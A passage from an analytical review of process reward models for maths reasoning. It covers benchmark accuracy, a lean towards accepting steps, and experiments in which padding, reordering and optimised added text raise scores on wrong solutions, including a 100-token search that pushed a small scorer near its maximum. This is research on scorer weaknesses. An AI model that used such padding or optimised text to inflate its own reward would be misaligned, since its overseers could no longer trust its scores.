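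The first of these numbers is less impressive than it looks, because about 84% of the steps in PRMBench are correct. A scorer that accepted every step would get an F1 of about 91.5, a negative F1 of zero and a PRMScore of about 46. Qwen's lead over such a scorer comes entirely from the incorrect steps it rejects. The larger Qwen PRM had a PRMScore of 68.2, and the best general models reached 68.8. Three human volunteers, who judged a sample of 450 traces, scored 83.8.

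Results vary greatly by type of error. The table shows the percentage of planted steps that each scorer rejected.

| Planted error | Qwen PRM, 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 3.5 | 70.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 16.3 | 66.2 |
| Missing condition | 18.1 | 34.7 |
| Plausible statement, subtly altered | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| Contradiction of another step | 37.6 | 74.3 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 39.1 | 80.4 |
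| False statement | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 60.5 | 56.5 |

The first row is a questionable test of a PRM. In one example, a trace converts 1,000,000 lire into dollars by calculating 1.50 / 1200 = 0.00125. GPT-4o inserted a step that repeats this calculation, and the benchmark counts the repetition as an error. But the step is true, so a PRM trained to judge correctness should accept it. GPT-4o scored 70.4% on this row, but it accepted only 66.5% of the good steps in the same traces.

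Missing conditions are a more serious weakness. If a trace divides by x without ruling out x = 0, every line may look right, and the reader has to notice the missing condition. Confident false statements were the easiest errors for Qwen's PRM to detect, perhaps because their wording reveals them.

The Math-Shepherd PRM and another open PRM, ReasonEval-7B, detected errors better when they came later in a trace, while the proprietary general models did about equally well throughout. In one trace, GPT-4o had inserted the formula for a sum of sines where the problem needed a product. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored the first seven incorrect steps between 0.64 and 0.79, only a little below the correct steps before them. Its score fell to 0.36 at the eighth, which states the answer. This fits the earlier finding that several open PRMs give their lowest scores at the end.

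Song and colleagues also compared PRMScores with best-of-8 accuracy. For seven PRMs on two benchmarks, the rank correlation (Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.05. For 13 PRMs on four benchmarks, it was 0.28, so the two rankings are weakly related at best. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) later organised a similar test by patterns of reasoning rather than types of error.

### Proofs by stronger models

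The traces in both benchmarks come from models that are now old. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended response, so a scorer can't rely on having seen the final answer.

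Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions, but only 37.3 on the same task in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark. On the latter, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 8.4 and GPT-5 scored 69.7. GPT-5 reached 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked it to grade every step and counted the first one it rejected as its answer. These scores date from October 2025, so they don't cover newer models.

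The fall can't be attributed to harder problems alone, because the traces also come from stronger models and the grading is stricter. *Hard2Verify* counts a true step as wrong if it lacks proper support. In one solution, Gemini claimed that two polynomials were identical but had shown only that they agreed at a single point. The annotators rejected the step, while an open model from ByteDance accepted it without mentioning the gap. Qwen's PRM was not trained on labels that require this level of justification. Pandit and colleagues describe its result as far below random guessing, for which they assume an F1 of 50. That comparison is too harsh, because random guessing would rarely find the exact step.

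The weaker general models accepted nearly every step, whether or not it was correct. From the strongest model to the weakest, the share of incorrect steps rejected fell almost to zero, while the share of correct steps accepted rose towards 100%. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on this test. The order roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a scorer needs a certain level of mathematical ability before it can find errors at all.

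### The lean towards acceptance

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that PRMs share this tendency. They list acceptance and rejection rates on PRMBench:

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted (%) | Incorrect steps rejected (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.36 | 30.66 | 65.5 |
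| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29 | 50.89 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25 | 73.92 | 50.5 |

Qwen's PRM rejects only about 31% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench. About 16% of all steps in the benchmark are incorrect, compared with about 12% of the steps it accepts, so its approval alone is little evidence that a step is correct. The rejection rate is low partly because PRMBench counts redundant and circular steps as errors. Without them, the rate would be about 38%, based on the published averages for each error type, which is still poor.

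ThinkPRM and GenPRM are generative verifiers, which write out their checking before they give a verdict. GenPRM rejects almost half of the correct steps in Agrawal and colleagues' table, which contradicts their claim that generative PRMs also lean towards acceptance. It catches the most errors of the five PRMs but has the lowest PRMScore, because correct steps are about five times as common as incorrect ones. ThinkPRM and Qwen's PRM have nearly the same PRMScore but behave quite differently, so the separate rates for correct and incorrect steps are more informative than the combined score.

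The rates also depend on the cut-off. Song and colleagues report two conflicting pairs of rates for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM. In one place it accepts 88.5% of correct steps and rejects 42.7% of incorrect ones, and in another it accepts 30.1% and rejects 79.7%. Song and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a change of cut-off could produce it.

A lean towards acceptance matters because best-of-n selection picks from whatever the PRM scores highly, including the wrong traces it has failed to catch.

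### Label imbalance as a cause

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete traces are. The percentages differ because a trace with nine good steps and one fatal error counts as wrong but adds nine "correct" labels and one "incorrect" label to the training set.

PRMs usually train with cross-entropy on each step separately. If a step has label y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and the PRM gives it the score r, the loss is

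L = −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r).

If the PRM can't distinguish between the steps in a group, it gives them all the same score r. Their average loss is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r), where p is the share of steps that are correct, and it is lowest at r = p. If the group has the same mix as PRM800K, every step scores 0.731. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM accepts them all, including the 26.9% that are incorrect. When the PRM detects signs of an error, they must favour "incorrect" by more than 2.7 to 1 (0.731 / 0.269) before the score drops below 0.5. With balanced labels, anything above 1 to 1 would be enough.

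In this idealised case, then, imbalance has a real but mild effect. It raises all the scores without changing the order of the steps, and moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.731 would undo the effect. The effect on a real PRM could be larger, because it also has fewer incorrect steps to learn from. PRMBench has an even larger share of correct steps than PRM800K, so a well-calibrated scorer would still tend to accept steps there.

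The evidence that imbalance is the main cause is thin. The 73.1% figure describes PRM800K, but Qwen's released PRM was trained on the team's filtered rollout and judge labels. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, an older PRM trained on PRM800K, is much less biased towards accepting steps. Song and colleagues report that it accepts 66.4% of correct steps and rejects 48.5% of incorrect ones. The Math-Shepherd PRM, trained on lenient rollout labels, shows no such bias on PRMBench, where it accepts 51.5% of correct steps and rejects 61.1% of incorrect ones.

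An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues also suggests that label imbalance is not the main problem. They fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on matched pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect continuation of the same partial trace, so the two labels were equally common. With the usual step-by-step loss, the share of incorrect steps that the PRM accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. A loss that compares the two steps in each pair reduced it to 61.8% on the same data. However, balancing the labels may have helped so little because a short round of fine-tuning was not enough to reverse the effects of the PRM's original training.

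Noisy labels could also bias PRMs toward accepting steps, since rollouts mark many recoverable errors as correct. To separate this cause from imbalance, researchers could train two series of otherwise identical PRMs, starting from carefully checked human labels. The first series would vary the share of correct steps, say 50%, 73% and 90%, while keeping the labels accurate and the number of incorrect steps fixed. The second would keep the share of correct labels fixed while mislabeling a growing number of recoverable errors as correct. If imbalance is the cause, acceptance should rise in the first series for all kinds of error, and a new cut-off should largely remove the effect. If noise is the cause, the effect should be concentrated on recoverable errors, and no single cut-off would remove it, because the PRM would score those errors about as high as correct steps.

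Nobody appears to have run this comparison, and neither rollout noise nor imbalance fully explains the existing results. The PRM trained on human labels still passed 86.3% of correct Omni-MATH traces but located only 29.8% of the errors, so a gap between the two rates can arise without rollout noise (although finding the exact step is harder than passing a good trace). A single overall imbalance also can't explain why Qwen's PRM rejects 60.5% of confident false statements but only 18.1% of missing conditions. A simpler explanation for much of the lean toward accepting steps is that the PRM fails to detect the error, and imbalance then determines how it scores uncertain steps.

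### Errors that nobody selected

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favor traces that a PRM scores highly. The traces in these test sets were not selected this way, so their errors are not representative of those a PRM must detect in use. Models made the errors while solving problems normally, or GPT-4o inserted them on request. Rejecting 95 of 100 wrong traces would be an excellent benchmark result for a PRM, but a search for high scores will tend to return the other five, and a policy trained on those scores can learn to write more like them.

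PRMBench comes closest to testing edits, because each of its errors was made by changing a solution known to be correct. But most of these edits make a correct solution wrong, and the results count accepted and rejected steps rather than measuring the change in the solution's score. None of these benchmarks measures how much rewriting a wrong solution can raise its score while the mistake remains.

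## Edits that change a trace's score, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, three groups published experiments on open models in which they edited a trace, or the question above it, and compared the scores before and after. Some wrong traces scored higher after an edit, and some correct traces kept a high score after an edit made them wrong. The published averages often mix these two results, which makes it hard to tell how much an edit can raise a wrong trace's score.

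### Changing what the scorer reads

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much a scorer depends on the question. They sampled traces from Qwen and Llama models, scored each one by its last step, then changed the scorer's input and scored the trace again. In some runs they removed the question, replaced it with one from a different problem, or replaced the numbers in the original question with random ones. In others they kept the question and cut the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

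For Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, removing the question changed the scores less than attaching the wrong question did. Changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K. But these results don't show whether the edits inflated scores, because Xu and colleagues measured only the size of each change. A correct trace that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and a wrong one that rises from 0.4 to 0.9 both count as a change of 0.5.

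Their best-of-n results are more informative. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks. The Skywork PRMs chose among 16 traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and two scorers from the open-source project RLHFlow chose among eight traces from a much weaker Llama model.

| What the scorer reads | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Skywork PRM, 7B | RLHFlow ORM, 8B | RLHFlow PRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
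| Question and full trace | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| (Policy without a scorer) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Two of the printed averages for the larger Skywork PRM don't match the benchmark scores beside them, so the table uses recalculated values (65.5 instead of 64.5 for the missing last half, and 64.5 instead of 64.7 for the wrong question). With either set of averages, the smaller Skywork PRM lost more when the last steps were missing than when the question was wrong, which contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement that the wrong question did the most damage to both Skywork PRMs.

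Xu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reward models mostly check whether a solution is consistent and that the question matters less than people assume. With the wrong question, the RLHFlow scorers did slightly worse than no scorer, whereas a scorer that ignored the question would have chosen the same traces as before. Removing the question also reduced the RLHFlow ORM's 10.4-point gain over the policy alone by 3.0 points, and the PRM's 8.2-point gain by 1.9. The Skywork PRMs had little to lose, since selection had gained them only two or three points.

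A trace also repeats much of the question. A reader who sees the rolls trace without its question can tell that the baker started with 48 rolls and sold a quarter of them in the morning, but not that the afternoon's third should be a third of the remainder. "A third of 48 is 16" is true, so a scorer without the question has no basis to mark step 3 down, although it could still catch an arithmetic error such as 48 − 12 = 34. Removing the question should therefore hide misreadings of the problem but leave arithmetic errors visible. Xu and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of error, so their averages can't confirm this.

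The loss from cutting the last steps is not much of a fault either, because under the last-step rule the scorer then rates the trace at its midpoint, before the policy has made its later mistakes.

### Eight edits to ProcessBench traces

Tiwari and colleagues edited the traces as well as the questions. They introduced their test set, PRM-BiasBench, in a 2025 workshop paper and used it in their longer 2026 study. They had GPT-4o edit traces from ProcessBench in eight ways, four meant to preserve the meaning and four meant to break it. In the 2026 study, they scored the traces with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, taking the lowest step score as the trace's score for Qwen's PRM and the last step's score for Skywork's. The table shows the average change in score, ΔR.

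| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | "Compute the sum" becomes "add the numbers together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it longer | A one-line division becomes two full sentences | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | "Can be expressed as" becomes "is" | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder its clauses | Josh's total of 4 apples comes before the reason for it | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap the question | A walk to work follows a question about rope | −0.32 | −0.20 |
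| Change the question's numbers | The walk is now 8 miles, but the trace still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an assumption | The trace suddenly assumes that a and b exceed 20 | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | The PRM sees only the trace | −0.07 | −0.20 |

In the first four rows, the average effect of restyling is slightly negative but close to zero, and most individual changes are smaller than 0.1 in either direction. This is encouraging, because earlier reward models often scored longer answers higher.

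The averages cover both correct and wrong traces, so they don't show how restyling affects wrong ones alone. The published example of a longer step starts with a wrong step, which divides both sides of 8x = 12 by 4 and concludes that x = 3, when the division gives 2x = 3. The longer version keeps the mistake, so the edit preserves the step's label, but Tiwari and colleagues don't give the longer version's score.

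Some traces can also gain from rewording even when the average change is near zero. For Skywork's PRM, rewording changes the score by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, about a third of reworded traces score higher, and fewer than one in a hundred gain more than 0.1. GPT-4o made these edits without seeing the scores. A writer who tried many wordings and kept the highest-scoring one could gain more than the average, and text optimised against the scorer can gain far more.

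### What the large drops mean

Adding an assumption to a trace lowers its score by 0.78 on Qwen's PRM but by only 0.15 on Skywork's. This difference may not mean that Qwen's PRM detects a logical error that Skywork's misses.

In the example, the edit adds an assumption that a and b are both greater than 20 to a trace that finds a remainder on division by 20, and the rest of the trace is unchanged. If no later step uses the assumption, the calculation is as sound as before and the answer is still right. A strict grader might object that the trace now covers only some values of a and b, while a lenient one might call the added sentence irrelevant. Skywork's PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which an unused assumption barely affects, so a small drop in score may be appropriate. A large drop is easier to justify for a PRM that scores each step's correctness.

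The same doubt applies to the edited traces whose scores Qwen's PRM did not lower. Tiwari and colleagues describe two clusters of score changes, one near −1 and one near zero. If every trace lost either its whole score or nothing, an average change of −0.78 would mean that about 22% kept their scores. Some of these may contain errors that the PRM missed, and others may contain harmless edits. GPT-4o confirmed that the planted assumption was present, but people inspected only the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5, so they would have missed harmless edits that left the score unchanged.

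A score can't fall below zero, so a trace that starts at 0.3 can lose at most 0.3. Changing the question's numbers lowered scores on Qwen's PRM by 0.85 on average, so the original traces must have averaged at least 0.85 under the minimum rule. ProcessBench contains many wrong traces, and this PRM is fairly good at finding their errors, so a representative sample is unlikely to score that high. The traces behind this row were probably mostly correct, or at least ones that the PRM had accepted. The result therefore shows how well the PRM detects that a good trace no longer fits its question, but it is little evidence about whether an edit can raise a wrong trace's score.

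Changing the numbers is still the clearest test of the eight. If Jeff walks 8 miles each way, seven times a week, he covers 112 miles, but a trace that still uses 3 miles and five days gets 30. That answer is wrong, so the trace should score low whether the score represents correctness or the chance of success. Skywork's PRM lowered the score by 0.45 on average, about half as much as Qwen's. Tiwari and colleagues don't publish the average starting scores, so the relative size of that drop is unknown. It would be 90% of a starting score of 0.5 but only half of a starting score of 0.9.

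The results for swapped questions contradict each other. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalizes the mismatch, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen's mostly keeps its scores. Their summary table shows the opposite order, with an average change of −0.20 for Skywork (standard deviation 0.25) and −0.32 for Qwen. With that mean and standard deviation, at most 15% of Skywork's traces can have lost 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution, which could produce a small peak near −0.8 but is too few for reliable detection.

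One of the Skywork entries may be a mistake, because the rows for removing the question and swapping it have the same mean and standard deviation. In the best-of-16 test by Xu and colleagues, removing the question hardly mattered for the same PRM, while swapping it eliminated nearly all the benefit of selection. Until someone recalculates the table, it is safer not to rank the two PRMs on this edit.

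In a summary for ICML 2026, Tiwari and colleagues describe current PRMs as closer to fluency detectors than to reasoning checkers. The eight edits don't support this description of Qwen's PRM. Changing a number in the question lowers the score by 0.85, even though the trace stays just as fluent. The experiments in which they optimised text or trained a policy against the PRMs support their view better.

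### How extra steps raise a mean

None of these eight edits adds a step. When GPT-4o lengthened a trace, it added words to the existing steps. Adding whole steps can have a different effect because the aggregation rule then combines more scores.

Suppose a trace has k steps with a mean score of r̄, and someone inserts m more steps with a mean score of r̄_new. The old steps add up to k × r̄ and the new ones to m × r̄_new, so the new mean is (k r̄ + m r̄_new) / (k + m). Subtracting the old mean gives

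change in mean = m / (k + m) × (r̄_new − r̄).

The mean rises whenever the inserted steps score above the trace's average, whether or not they contribute anything. The rolls trace has k = 4 steps and a mean score of r̄ = 0.55. If the policy adds four harmless restatements, such as "so far, 36 rolls remain", and each scores 0.9, the mean rises by 4/8 × 0.35 = 0.175, even though the mistake in step 3 is still there.

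| Rule | Original trace | With four restatements at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| Last step | 0.3 | 0.9 if a restatement comes last, otherwise 0.3 |

The minimum stays the same, and the product falls because it penalizes long traces. The last-step rule is the easiest to exploit in this example, because a single restatement at the end would be enough.

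The formula also gives the number of restatements a trace needs to outscore another. For a target T between r̄ and r̄_new, the mean exceeds T when m > k (T − r̄) / (r̄_new − T). If a correct trace has a mean of 0.7, the rolls trace matches it with three restatements and exceeds it with four.

Padding gives no advantage if every trace gets the same amount. Suppose all traces for a problem have four steps and each receives four restatements scored at 0.9. Each new mean is half the old mean plus 0.45. A trace at 0.95 drops to 0.925 and the rolls trace rises from 0.55 to 0.725, so the gap between them halves but the order stays the same. A wrong trace gains an advantage only if it has more padding than the other traces, or padding that scores better.

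The formula assumes that the scores of the old steps stay the same, but an inserted sentence can change the scores of all the steps after it. If the old steps' scores change by d on average, the mean changes by a further k / (k + m) × d. In the rolls trace, a d of −0.35 would cancel the gain. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether padding works on a real PRM.

### Restating, reordering and sounding certain

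In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula and tested padding and two other edits. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five traces for each of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, MATH and PRMBench. In half of the traces, the model then planted an error near the middle and continued from it to a wrong answer. Removing unusable traces left 4,687. They counted a trace as correct if its final answer was right.

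They edited the traces in three ways:

- Step inflation inserts restatements, with openings such as "To summarise the progress so far".
- Reordering moves whole steps, but only where no step ends up before another step that it depends on. In some versions, the step that the PRM scores highest moves as far forward or back as possible.
- Confidence words such as "clearly", "trivially" or "by definition" go in front of each step.

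Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited traces. They judged 3.6% of the step inflations, 11.3% of the reorderings and 1.1% of the confidence edits invalid because the edit had changed the answer or damaged the reasoning. Shihab and colleagues removed these invalid traces, but nobody checked the edited traces outside the sample, so about one in nine of the unchecked reorderings is probably invalid too. A PRM that correctly gives these traces lower scores would seem to be reacting to a harmless change of order.

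Shihab and colleagues use two main measures. One is the drop in the correlation between trace scores and correctness (a correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no correlation). The other is the inflation rate, the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. Each cell in the last three columns shows the drop in correlation, then the inflation rate.

| Scorer, as named in the paper | Original correlation | Step inflation | Reordering | Confidence words |
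|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 8B | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM, 7B | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM, 8B | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |

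Confidence words had the smallest effect on the correlation for all five scorers, which agrees with Tiwari and colleagues' finding on rewording. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that light rewording has little effect on these PRMs when it is done without reference to the score.

Adding or moving whole steps had a much larger effect. As a control, Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler into the traces and scored them with the Math-Shepherd PRM. The correlation fell by only 0.012, compared with 0.128 for restatements. They call the 0.012 drop statistically insignificant, although their interval of ±0.005 excludes zero. The content of the inserted text seems to matter, not only its length.

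A general 8-billion-parameter Llama model also classified each trace as right or wrong. Its correlation before any edits was 0.340, lower than that of most of the PRMs, but no edit reduced it by more than 0.014. The model labels the trace as a whole, so it has no step scores for extra steps to dilute.

Shihab and colleagues scored each trace by the mean of its step scores for all five PRMs, although the minimum suits Qwen's PRM better and the last step's score suits Skywork's. The 47.6% rate for Qwen's PRM was therefore measured with the mean and might be much lower with the minimum.

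It is unclear exactly which Skywork and DeepSeek models Shihab and colleagues tested. They name a Skywork PRM with 8 billion parameters, but the PRMs in Skywork's public collection have 1.5 and 7 billion, and Skywork describes the 8-billion-parameter model in that series as a chat model. The report they cite for the PRM covers a different Skywork series, whose models are trained to solve problems. They also name deepseek-math-7b-prm, but DeepSeek's collection of mathematical models contains base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-learning versions and no PRM. Another group could have released a model under either name, or the names could be mistakes. Without the exact model files, other researchers can't reproduce the results for these two models.

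For the RLHFlow row, the experiments name the model as Llama3.1-8B-PRM, which RLHFlow does list, but the paper's reference points to a model with a different name, trained on traces from DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues used the model trained on DeepSeek traces, and it raised their policy's accuracy from 24.8 to 33.0. A correlation of only 0.100 would be surprisingly low for a scorer that useful. The two groups may have tested different models, or Shihab and colleagues may have read the scores incorrectly. Either way, the low inflation rates in this row are weak evidence of robustness.

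### Which traces gained

The inflation rates are the most relevant numbers so far on whether a wrong trace's score can rise, but they combine correct and wrong traces. At least about half of the traces are wrong. If exactly half are wrong, a combined rate of 47.6% could mean that scores rose for 95.2% of the wrong traces and none of the correct ones, or the reverse.

Wrong traces probably make up a good part of the 47.6%. A score can't exceed 1, so a trace that already scores above 0.91 can't rise by 10%, the threshold for counting as inflated. Correct traces should be more common among these high scorers, and wrong traces among the rest. The 10% threshold also includes some trivial changes, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.12.

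The Math-Shepherd results for step inflation fit this reading. The average score fell by 0.027, but 22.4% of traces gained more than 10%. Under the formula, if the restatements score 0.7, they raise the score of a trace with a mean of 0.4 and lower the score of one with a mean of 0.95. The average change over all traces can therefore be close to zero or negative while wrong traces gain relative to correct ones.

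Adding the same number of restatements should affect shorter traces more, because the restatements make up a larger share of the steps. For Qwen's PRM, step inflation reduced the correlation by 0.108 on GSM8K, which has the shortest traces, compared with 0.089 overall.

Padding may work better on some PRMs than on others because their scores represent different things. A PRM that judges only whether each step is correct should give a true restatement a high score, even after an error. Qwen's PRM gave near-perfect scores to the steps after the error in the flamingo trace. Adding three restatements that each score 0.98 would raise that trace's mean from 0.79 to 0.87, just enough to count as inflated.

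A PRM that estimates the chance of success should respond differently, because repeating a step doesn't change the solution's likely outcome. If each restatement in the rolls trace got the same score as the step it repeats, the eight scores would be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and their mean would still be 0.55. This fits the low rate in the Skywork row, if that model is one of Skywork's PRMs.

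Reordering may have the opposite pattern. Shihab and colleagues plotted the Math-Shepherd scores of correct and corrupted traces separately. After reordering, the scores of corrupted traces shifted upward, while those of correct traces stayed roughly the same. This is the clearest sign in the three studies that an edit can raise the scores of wrong traces in particular, although it comes from a plot without published averages for the two groups.

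Shihab and colleagues explain the weaker correlation as the effect of random noise. If an edit adds noise that is unrelated to both the original score and correctness, the new correlation is

ρ′ = ρ × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²),

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the original scores and σ_η that of the noise. For the Math-Shepherd PRM to fall from 0.381 to 0.229 in this way, the noise would need a standard deviation 1.33 times as large as that of the scores themselves. Their plot also contradicts the assumption. If wrong traces rise and correct ones don't, the change is related to correctness.

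Another possible explanation is how the Math-Shepherd PRM was trained. If a six-step trace has an error at step 2, and no rollout from that point on reaches the correct answer, its hard labels are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.17. If steps 3 and 4 don't depend on the error, moving them before it changes the labels to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and raises the mean to 0.5, even though the trace has the same steps and the same error. Reordering a correct trace this way doesn't change the mean, because every label is still 1.

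Even a PRM that predicted its rollout labels perfectly would triple this wrong trace's mean score, because the mean depends on how early the error appears. The minimum and the last-step score would stay at zero. Some of the sensitivity to reordering may come from the PRM itself, particularly since a few of the reorderings were broken. Scoring the same edited traces all three ways, and reporting wrong traces separately, would show how much of the inflation comes from the aggregation rule.

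## Text optimised against the scorer, 2025 to 2026

Tiwari and colleagues automated a search for added text that raises a PRM's scores and ran it against three open PRMs. The search pushed the smallest PRM's scores on wrong traces close to the maximum but had little effect on the other two.

### What a search can show

The search leaves each wrong trace as it is and changes only a piece of added text, e. Tiwari and colleagues looked for one text that works on many traces at once. The search tries to maximise the average score of N wrong traces with the text added,

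(1/N) × [R(q₁, τ₁ ⊕ e) + … + R(q_N, τ_N ⊕ e)],

where τ ⊕ e is trace τ with e added. Anyone who has the PRM's parameters can calculate which changes to e should raise this average, make them and repeat. The text doesn't have to make sense. Because the same text goes into solutions to different problems, it can hardly correct the mistakes in all of them, so a large rise in the average is score inflation.

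The highest score that any added text can reach is a worst case. A policy is very unlikely to write that text by chance, and most people who use a PRM have no reason to look for it. The maximum is still useful as a limit on the damage that text of the same kind can do. A high score proves that the PRM has a weakness, but a search may miss the maximum, so a low score may mean either that the PRM is robust or that the search was poor.

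Text optimised to fool a judge can produce a much higher false-positive rate than more natural text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, compares the two for language models that judge answers as right or wrong. Text found by searching a judge's own likely outputs raised the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic additions, the rate was 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

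### One text for eight wrong traces

Tiwari and colleagues used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. They ran the search on eight wrong traces for problems from the 2024 exam, then added the resulting text, unchanged, to eight wrong traces for problems from 2025. The second set tests whether the text also works on traces not used in the search. The added text was 1, 50 or 100 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

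| Scorer | 2024, no text | 2024, 100 tokens | 2025, no text | 2025, 1 token | 2025, 50 tokens | 2025, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The Skywork rows use the last step's score and the Qwen row uses the minimum, so their levels aren't comparable.

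For the smallest PRM, the text worked on nearly every new trace. The eight scores averaged 0.924 and no score can exceed 1, so all must be at least 0.39 and at least seven must be above 0.5. Without the text, at most four were above 0.5. The score is meant to estimate the chance of success, so a reminder to check the working might justify a small rise. It could not plausibly justify 0.92 for this experiment's 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which solves very few AIME problems.

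The optimised text consisted mostly of mathematical connectives and formatting marks. Tiwari and colleagues infer that the PRM matches patterns of fluent mathematical writing. But adding connectives alone isn't enough to raise the score. In the earlier editing experiments, putting words such as "clearly" in front of each step had little effect on other PRMs. Adding length alone isn't enough either. The 100-token search started at an average score of 0.11, below the 0.237 for the traces alone, presumably because it began with random text.

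Many similar texts probably score high too, because the scores stayed high when Tiwari and colleagues varied the optimised text slightly. Their combined measure of the size of this region of similar texts and the height of its scores was 2.2 times as large as for random text.

The paper's introduction describes "consistent vulnerabilities" in leading PRMs and says that 100-token sequences push scores above 0.9. Only the smallest of the three PRMs gave scores that high.

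### Why the two larger scorers held

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size gives some protection. The two Skywork PRMs offer the cleanest comparison, because they come from the same family and were tested with the same aggregation rule and text position. Still, this is only one pair of models, and the paper lists a single set of search settings, which may have suited the smaller model better. The larger Skywork PRM gave the 2024 traces 0.222 with the one token found by the search, below the 0.287 it gave them with nothing added.

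Results for other scorers don't support a general rule about size. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight general reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a weakness in the scorer. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the result for Qwen's PRM to the minimum rule, arguing that text that raises one step's score lowers another's. The rule does make the search harder. In the rolls trace, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, raising step 3 to 0.9 raises the minimum only to 0.3, because step 4 is then the lowest. The calculation that guides the search also uses only each trace's current lowest step, so it doesn't register when a change lowers the other steps' scores.

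The position of the text also differed. Text at the end of a trace can't change the scores of earlier steps, so it can't raise the trace score under the minimum rule. Tiwari and colleagues therefore put the text between the question and the solution for Qwen's PRM, but after the solution for Skywork's. The text for Skywork's PRM came right where the PRM gives the only score that counts, while the text for Qwen's had to raise the weakest steps of eight different solutions from further away. To separate the two factors, researchers could put the text before the solution for all three PRMs and calculate both the minimum and the last-step score.

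Neither factor shows that Qwen's PRM is robust, because the search failed even on the traces it was optimising for. Their average score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 added tokens, and to 0.355 with one. An attacker can add nothing, so the highest average score they can get on these traces is at least 0.658. The large drop from a single token suggests that inserting any text before the solution lowers the scores. Inserting neutral text of the same length in the same place would test this.

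The starting score of 0.658 already shows a weakness in Qwen's PRM. The eight wrong traces averaged that score under the minimum rule, so at least three of them must have had every step above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, those three would have passed before the search began.

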